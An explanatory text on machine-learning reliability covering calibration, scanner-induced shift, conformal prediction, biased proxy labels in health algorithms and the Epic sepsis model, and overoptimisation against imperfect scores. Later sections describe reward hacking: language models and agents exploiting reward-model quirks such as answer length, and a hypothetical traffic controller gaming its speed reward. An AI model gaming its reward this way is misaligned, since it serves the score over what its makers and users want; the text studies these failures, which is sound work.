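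A developer can improve the probabilities with an ensemble, by training several networks from different random starting weights and averaging their outputs. If two networks give pneumonia probabilities of 90% and 10% for an image, the average is 50%, and their disagreement shows that the training data did not determine the answer. If both give 50%, the average is the same, but both outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous.

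*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early comparison, tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on data that differed more and more from the training data, including images with increasing blur and noise. Accuracy fell and calibration generally worsened as the shift grew. Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence by dividing all its logits by one number fitted to familiar data. It worked well on that kind of data but much less well under shift. Ensembles performed best overall under shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

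Ensembles are less suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that with more training data, the networks that plausibly fit the data become more alike, so they disagree less even on inputs unlike the training data. In their experiment with a related method, detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew. Networks that share a shortcut can also agree on a wrong answer. This is a weakness of agreement-on-the-line forecasts and possibly of the CORE Score for ligand poses.

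### The same slide on five scanners

Calibration can change even when the patients and tissue stay the same. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned each of 384 breast-cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five machines. They compared 14 networks that turn tissue images into embeddings, 13 of them made for pathology. For each network, they trained classifiers on American slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three molecular markers, then tested the classifiers on all five sets of scans.

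AUC mostly changed little between scanners, although one scanner tended to give lower AUCs for tumour grade. But for most pairs of scanners, the same slides got systematically different probabilities, so a fixed cut-off such as 50% could classify a patient differently depending on the scanner. Agreement among the five resulting classifications ranged from a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. Two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical probabilities.

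Thiringer and colleagues compared predictions between scanners, not with the observed frequency of each outcome, so they did not measure ECE. But if the predictions from two scanners put the patients in the same order with different probabilities, at most one set of probabilities can be well calibrated. A hospital that replaced its scanner and checked only the AUC could easily miss the change in probabilities.

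CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which learned from text as well as images, gave the most consistent results on most tasks but did not have the highest AUCs. Consistency can also be misleading. A network trained on ordinary photographs gave fairly consistent answers for HER2, a marker that only 8.8% of the patients had, probably because it so often predicted the more common result.

Making embeddings less sensitive to scanners does not necessarily improve calibration. After the extra training in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, expected calibration error (ECE) increased for several of the seven tissue models.

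### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct label, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

Suppose a developer sets aside 99 labelled cases that the model was not trained on and wants the sets to contain the correct label 90% of the time. The developer computes an error score for each case, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label, and takes the 90th lowest score as a cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set includes any label with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 70% and 30% gets both labels, and one with 90% and 10% gets only the first.

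The guarantee works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general,

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the developer accepts. This holds for any model, however bad, although a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

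Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average across patients. The prediction sets could be right for everyone in a large group and wrong for everyone in a group that makes up 10% of patients. A set counts as correct if it contains the recorded label, so the method does not correct for wrong labels.

The coverage guarantee can fail under distribution shift. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. Overall coverage is then 90% at a hospital where 20% of patients are older, but 80% at one where 60% are older.

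Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the guarantee with weights. Each labelled case gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which says how much more common such an input is in the new setting. If age is the only thing that differs between the two hospitals, each older patient gets a weight of 60/20 = 3 and each younger one 40/80 = 0.5. The developer then chooses the cut-off from the weighted scores, also giving the new patient a weight. In this example the cut-off rises, and the sets become larger, until coverage at the second hospital is back to at least 90%.

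This method works only for covariate shift, and the developer has to know the density ratio w(x), which nobody knows for whole images. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but the guarantee is then only approximate. The method also can't make up for missing data. If a new input is of a kind that hardly occurred in the old setting, its weight becomes so large that the prediction set includes every label. Such a set correctly shows that the method can't rule out any label, but it doesn't help with a diagnosis.

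### Tests for a change in the data as a whole

A hospital can also use a two-sample test to compare a batch of recent images with a batch of old ones. The test measures how much the batches differ and how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance if both came from the same distribution. It can find a shift that is invisible in any single image, and it needs no labels.

For a single number, such as a patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It finds the value at which the shares of the two batches lying below it differ most. Images have too many dimensions for this, so researchers may use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities:

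MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches of images come from the same distribution, the measured difference between them is close to zero. To find out what counts as close, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the images between the two batches and recalculates the difference.

Operators can also test the model's outputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared many ways of reducing images to fewer numbers before testing them. The best method overall was to run each image through an already trained classifier, then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities for each class, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

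A statistically significant result may still be unimportant. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with 100 cases in each batch, a gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, but with 10,000 in each it only has to be about 2 points. A large hospital could therefore get an alarm for a difference that has no effect on diagnosis, while a small clinic could miss a serious one.

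Testing the outputs should help filter out irrelevant changes, but the evidence on tissue images is thin and inconsistent. In a bachelor's thesis, Hinke (2025) concluded that measures tied to the classifier can serve as rough indicators of lost performance on new scanners, while the maximum mean discrepancy may also pick up harmless shifts. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021) had tested one of the classifier-based measures on networks that find dividing cells. The networks' average F1 score fell from 0.683 on the scanner used in training to 0.359 on images from another scanner, but the size of the measured shift had a correlation of only 0.039 with performance.

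Concept shift can be impossible to detect from a model's inputs and outputs alone. If doctors redefine a disease but the images stay the same, the model's outputs stay the same too, so only new labels can reveal the errors. Conversely, an outbreak of pneumonia will change both the images and the outputs even if the model reads every X-ray correctly.

### When the model chooses actions

The operator of a model that controls something may hope to get a warning by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. A world model predicts how a scene will change after each possible action. A planner uses it to try out sequences of actions and picks the one that seems to end closest to the goal.

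*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. It ran 256 trials in each of four settings, ranging from starting points in the training data to scenes with random movements and altered colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar. Within a setting, though, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. The error could help show that the setting had changed, but it was little help in predicting whether a particular plan would work. One possible reason is that the error is an average over everything the model represents, while success may depend on a few details, such as exactly where the agent touches the block.

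The plans also failed more often when colours changed. In a separate test, one of the models succeeded in 50.8% of trials with the normal appearance, 12.0% when the agent had a different colour and 6.0% when the background did.

Even a reliable warning may not indicate how a controller should change its behaviour. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated walking robot three to eight times heavier. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of at least 0.99 and caught more than 95% of the unfamiliar observations at a 5% false-alarm rate, including at weights not used to set it up. These are the same rates as in the hospital example, but the robot's situation is easier because its torso stays heavy, so a controller could wait for several alerts in a row before reacting.

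Correcting the robot's movements was much harder. With a torso three or five times the normal weight, its average score was about 26, compared with more than 900 under changes it could cope with, such as lower friction. Retraining the controller directly made it worse at normal walking. The most successful approach left the controller alone and added a small learned correction for each known type of shift. This raised the score by 5 to 8 points, which was statistically significant, but the robot could still barely walk. The detector's features were also almost useless for telling known changes from new ones, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.67 across eight methods.

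Detection was not always easy, either. When Zhao weakened the robot's motors, its score fell to about 63. A simpler rule, which compared each observation with the averages for normal walking and for each known shift, still classed 46% of the observations as normal.

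## What goes wrong when the training label is not the thing wanted?

A model learns to predict its training label, even where that label differs from what its makers wanted. If a hospital wants to find sick patients but trains a model on who received treatment, the model will learn who tends to get treated. A detector for unfamiliar inputs won't catch this, because the patients may look exactly like those in the training data.

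Developers accept such labels because training takes thousands of examples with answers, and the easiest answers to get are those already recorded for another purpose, such as billing. An insurer knows what each patient cost last year, but nobody has recorded how much care each patient needed.

A model that predicts its label perfectly can still fail at the real task. Suppose patients in group A cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, while those in group B cost $1,600 because they find it harder to get care. A hospital wants to help its sickest patients and ranks everyone by predicted cost. If every prediction is exactly right, a group A patient with four illnesses and a group B patient with five get the same score, because both cost $8,000, even though the group B patient is sicker.

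### Predicting cost in place of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims and predicted total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

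The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

Testing the algorithm against its own label, cost, would have missed the problem. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a given score predicted roughly the same cost for both groups. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared each group's scores with a separate measure, the patients' health.

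This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination.

A simulation estimated who was missing out by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure isn't a forecast for a retrained model, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, and only replaced White patients with Black ones.

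A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The table shows the share of each outcome that those patients accounted for.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
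|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models were fairly similar at finding patients who would be expensive or ill, but the share of Black patients among those they found nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who compared only the models' overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label.

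Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its national data for 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. This is an unusually clear proxy failure because it occurred without a new hospital or an unfamiliar kind of patient. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

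### Predicting sepsis or a doctor's suspicion of it

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. The software company Epic sells hospitals a model that repeatedly scans each patient's record and scores their sepsis risk from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

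*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

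Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported Epic's reply that the study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do first and had used a low alert threshold. The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the discrepancy to the label. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had set the onset at the time a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients doctors would recognise as having sepsis, and when. Singh said that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, but did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

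Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model warns of sepsis before doctors suspect it. For 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they took each patient's highest score up to one of three points: discharge, when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, or the first sign that a doctor suspected it. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but not doctors' orders.

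| Scores counted | Epic's AUC | Simple model's AUC | Sepsis cases that Epic's model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | – | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is no better than chance, since 4.9% of all the stays involved sepsis. One likely reason is what researchers call label leakage. The model's inputs include antibiotics, and a prescription is good evidence of sepsis, but only because a doctor already suspects an infection.

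Leakage probably explains only part of the drop between the last two rows. The simple model did not use doctors' orders as an input, yet its AUC also fell, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's. Any model has less information early in a stay, so leakage may account for only about 0.06 of the drop for Epic's model.

### The hospital, the label or the timing?

The 2021 test changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the fall in AUC. Later studies make it possible to examine each change separately.

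Kamran and colleagues kept the hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same, and the AUC still ranged from 0.87 to 0.47 depending on timing. The 0.87 is higher than Epic's own figures, even though Epic had not used Michigan's data to develop the model. So the scores could still separate patients with sepsis from the others at a new hospital, but mostly once the signs were obvious.

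The model's performance also varies by hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, using the same definition and timing rule. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from University of Michigan IHPI, describes an earlier study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher rate of sepsis would not by itself lower the AUC. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

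The definition of sepsis has a smaller but noticeable effect on measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 for a definition used in public health surveillance, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.94 for one that the US government uses to judge hospitals. The model did best on the government's definition, although it was trained on Sepsis-3.

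None of these studies tested the first version at Michigan against Epic's original label, so they don't show how much each cause contributed to the original drop.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In the four health systems, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, higher than the first version's at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

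Dutta and colleagues hid the model's scores from doctors, so alerts could not influence treatment. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still depend on doctors' suspicions or on information available later in a hospital stay.

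It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from a better label, because Epic also changed the type of model and the hospitals retrained it on local data. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

The Sepsis-3 label also comes late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At one of the four health systems, the second version's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before patients met the definition. If doctors there would have wanted to start treatment seven hours before that point, a typical correct alert would come about five hours too late.

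### Four ways a proxy can fail

Medical costs were a poor guide to need even before anyone used them to choose patients. Other proxies work well until people start to rely on them. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who first stated it in 1975 about statistical patterns used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which matter more the harder someone optimises the proxy.

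In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also favours cases whose scores are inflated by large errors. The molecule with the best docking score out of a million probably binds less well than its score suggests. Suppose true binding strength has a standard deviation of 2, the error has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are normal and independent. Molecules that score 10 above average are then only 8 above average in true strength, on average.

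Choosing by score still helps in this example. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can do harm when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal. Among the top candidates, higher scores then tend to go with lower true values.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the relationship it relied on no longer holds. For one protein, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that a molecule's weight predicted its binding strength almost as well as the best model did. But a chemist who kept choosing heavier molecules would eventually pick ones too big for the protein's binding pocket.

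In causal failure, someone's actions change the link between the proxy and the goal. The Sepsis-3 label requires orders for both a culture and antibiotics. If alerts lead doctors to order these more often, more alerts will look correct even if no more patients have sepsis. Doctors in the four health systems saw the alerts, so this could have inflated the results there, although recorded sepsis did not become more common.

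Adversarial failure involves somebody with different aims, such as a student who keeps rewriting machine-generated text until a detector classifies it as human.

### Testing a proxy

A developer can test a proxy by getting a costly direct measure for a small sample of cases and comparing it with the model's scores. For a model that ranks patients by need, this could mean paying doctors to review some patients' full records. The comparison should look at each group separately:

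gap at score s = average need in group A at score s − average need in group B at score s

If the health-cost algorithm's scores meant the same thing for Black and White patients, both groups would have the same average number of chronic illnesses at every score. At the 97th percentile, the averages differed by 1.0.

The sample should come mainly from the range where the score affects a decision, because a proxy can track need well across all patients and still fail among the few who qualify for help. Sampling there also saves money. Suppose the number of illnesses among high scorers has a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one illness between groups at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 63 high-scoring patients from each group. If the developer sampled all patients at random, finding that many above the 97th percentile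 would take about 2,100 reviews per group.

When a prediction is supposed to prompt an action, the test should count only predictions made before anyone has acted. Developers can also compare several possible labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing labels for racial bias. The paper concludes that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased label among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses.

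The direct measure is also often missing, late or biased. For sepsis, the closest thing to a direct measure is a doctor's review of the patient's record. Reviewing all 227,091 hospital visits in the 2026 validation this way would have been impractical, so the study used automatic labels.

There were also good reasons to predict cost. Insurers measure it precisely, and saving money was one of the care programme's aims. Health has no single measure, and a count of chronic illnesses may miss undiagnosed ones, so patients who struggle to get care may look healthier than they are. Even a perfect measure of need would be a proxy, because the hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme.

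Developers can partly address this by using several measures with different sources of error. Obermeyer and colleagues counted diagnoses and also examined blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which don't depend on a doctor having recorded a diagnosis. On all of these measures, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so errors in the diagnosis records are unlikely to explain the gap.

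## What happens when a model is optimised hard against an imperfect score?

When a program searches for whatever gets the highest score, the true quality of what it finds usually rises at first, then levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Pushing a proxy score past the point where real quality stops improving is called overoptimisation. Goodhart's law also covers milder cases, but overoptimisation is the case that matters most to people who use AI to design things. A program that designs drugs can keep inventing molecules until it finds one whose score is far too high, whereas a hospital that ranks patients by a flawed score can only choose among the patients it has.

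### Why a search finds the score's mistakes

The score often comes from a model trained on a limited set of examples, such as molecules that chemists had already tested. The score is most reliable for candidates similar to those examples. A search for higher scores tends to move away from them, so the search itself causes distribution shift.

Imagine that a model predicts drug activity for a million candidate molecules. It is always right about the 990,000 that resemble its training data, and it gives top scores to the 100 of them that work. The other 10,000 are unlike its training data and none of them work, but the model gives top scores to 500 of them. Its predictions are correct for 99.95% of the candidates, so an ordinary test would find almost nothing wrong with it, yet 500 of its 600 top-scoring molecules are useless. A generator can make this worse by learning what those 500 have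 in common and producing more like them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a score as a mixture:

score = a × true quality + (1 − a) × spurious feature

With a = 0.6, an output with quality 0.8 and none of the spurious feature scores 0.48. An output with quality 0.4 and the feature at full strength scores 0.64, so a search for the highest score selects it over the first. If outputs like the second were rare in the training data, the score could still have looked like a good predictor of quality there.

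### Designing molecules against a learned score

Early tests of molecule generators often measured how high they could push penalised logP, a score based on how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. A very long chain of carbon atoms scores extremely high. In *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021), every generator compared reached scores well above any in the dataset.

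Docking scores have similar weaknesses. When *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) optimised only the docking score for one protein, the best-scoring molecules were heavy, greasy and unlike real drugs. Greasy molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, but the docking score did not measure either problem.

A chemist can see what is wrong with a chain of carbon atoms, but it is harder to tell whether a plausible molecule scores highly because it would work or because of a quirk in the predictor. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues designed a test for this using control scores (*On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, 2019). Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto later repeated and extended it (*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, 2022).

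Renz and colleagues took three datasets of molecules, each labelled active or inactive against one protein, and split each dataset in half. They then trained three classifiers:

- The first learned from one half, and the generator tried to maximise its score.
- The second learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The third learned from the other half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that predicted "active". The generator had no access to the second and third scores. A truly active molecule should have scored well on all three classifiers, while one that scored well because of a quirk in the first should not have scored well on the others. With three different generators, the first score rose while the other two stalled at much lower values and sometimes fell.

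Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the classifier and its training data. Langevin and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked, as a baseline, whether the three classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules and scored them all. For EGFR, one of the three proteins, the molecules that scored highest on the first classifier, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the third, even though no generator had produced them. Each dataset had only 667 to 842 molecules, including 40 to 140 active ones, so classifiers with similar accuracy could easily disagree about which molecules were best.

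The control scores during generation never fell below the range expected from the classifiers' existing disagreement. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the start, and the gap mostly disappeared. They also started the generators from molecules in the same dataset instead of a general chemical database, so some of the improvement may have come from searching closer to the training data.

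For a chemist, it makes little practical difference whether the generator or the classifier causes the problem, because in the original datasets the molecules with the highest first scores were overrated either way. The reanalysis suggests an easy check before starting a search, which is to compare several equally accurate predictors on held-out molecules. If their predictions for the best molecules already disagree, optimising for any one predictor's score is unlikely to help.

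Even in the tasks where all three scores rose together, however, some generated molecules had repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no chemist would want in a drug. The three classifiers were trained on similar data and used the same description of each molecule, so their agreement could not reveal the problem. They predicted only activity, but a drug must also be stable and possible to make.

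Designers of proteins and materials face the same problem when they work offline, searching against a model fitted to a fixed set of measurements without running new experiments. Suppose a laboratory has measured thousands of versions of an enzyme, each with one or two changes, and a model learns that each of ten changes raises the temperature the enzyme can withstand by one degree. A search combines all ten, and the model predicts a gain of ten degrees. But some of the changes may interfere with each other, and the protein may not fold at all. The laboratory could discover this by making and measuring a few of the proposed designs, but not by testing the model on more versions with one or two changes.

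### Measuring the rise and fall

Laboratory tests are slow, so drug designers can measure true quality only a few times during a search. Language models allow a more controlled experiment. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those choices. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check the gold model's score at every stage.

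The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means a harder search. Gao and colleagues measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the chosen answers. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

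Strictly, this is the most that the KL divergence can be, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes. Writing d for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d(α − βd)

where the reward starts at zero and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the formula gives:

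| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), or 1.67, which corresponds to choosing from about 43 answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a lower true reward than choosing from 10. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so someone who saw only that score would think the search was still improving the answers.

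Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The formula is then

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

and the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this would be at d = 2.7, with a true reward of 1.36. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked much more alike.

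The decline also occurs in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted results from these methods well. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the curve's exact shape. These methods often exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not prevent the decline.

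### How much does a better proxy help?

A larger proxy model or more training data delays the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but above that, more data improved proxies of every size.

The returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could reach with up to 8,192 answers per question. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

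For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the gains slow down as M grows, but the data don't determine the exact form. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels weakened the fits slightly, to around 95% or 96%.

A simple theory predicts this slowdown. Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

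average gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question. The first limit applies to any search, because finding unusually good answers requires moving away from the usual ones. The second applies because M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers. Once the search has moved further than the data can guide it, more searching can't raise this upper limit. Developers with more data can therefore afford to search harder, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

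High proxy scores are also a poor basis for choosing between proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each to choose from up to 405 answers. The standard model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

### Why the true reward turns down

If errors in the score are independent and normally distributed, choosing higher scores still helps on average, as in the earlier docking example, so such errors can't by themselves explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

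A decline can also be sudden. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as their networks got larger. Suppose a traffic controller is rewarded for the average speed of cars on a motorway, but its makers wanted short journeys. It could score very well by holding cars back on the slip roads so that the motorway stays clear. A slightly larger network might adopt this strategy completely even if a small one never found it, so tests of the small network would give no warning.

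Gao and colleagues saw no such jump. When they used a language model five times as large, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they tried only two sizes, and both models were answering ordinary questions, where there may have been no drastically different strategy to discover.

Even a reward that stays the same everywhere can start to mislead once an agent can no longer improve one thing without giving up some of another. Karwowski and colleagues, whose work Aouad and colleagues summarise, explain this geometrically. For example, suppose a robot has two hours to clean a flat. A unit of tidiness takes one hour and a unit of cleanliness takes two. The owner cares only about cleanliness, but the robot's reward is tidiness plus cleanliness.

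An untrained robot wastes most of its time, so training can at first improve both cleanliness and tidiness. If they improve equally, the robot is using its full two hours by the time it reaches two-thirds of a unit of each, and its reward has risen from 0 to 1.33. After that, it can raise its reward only by cleaning less and tidying more, because tidying is quicker. It ends up with two units of tidiness and no cleanliness, for a reward of 2.

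In general, the ways an agent can divide its time form a shape with many flat sides. Training first moves through the interior, where a reasonable proxy and the true reward rise together. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. If designers can say how far apart the directions of the two rewards could be, they can stop training before it turns in a direction that might do harm. The cleaning robot would stop when its two hours were full. Because the rule has to guard against every reward that could be the true one, it can stop training too early. If the owner had cared only about tidiness, stopping there would have given up two-thirds of the possible gain.

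### What limits on drift can and cannot do

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by keeping the optimised model close to the original, most often by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to the original but did not improve the true reward at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

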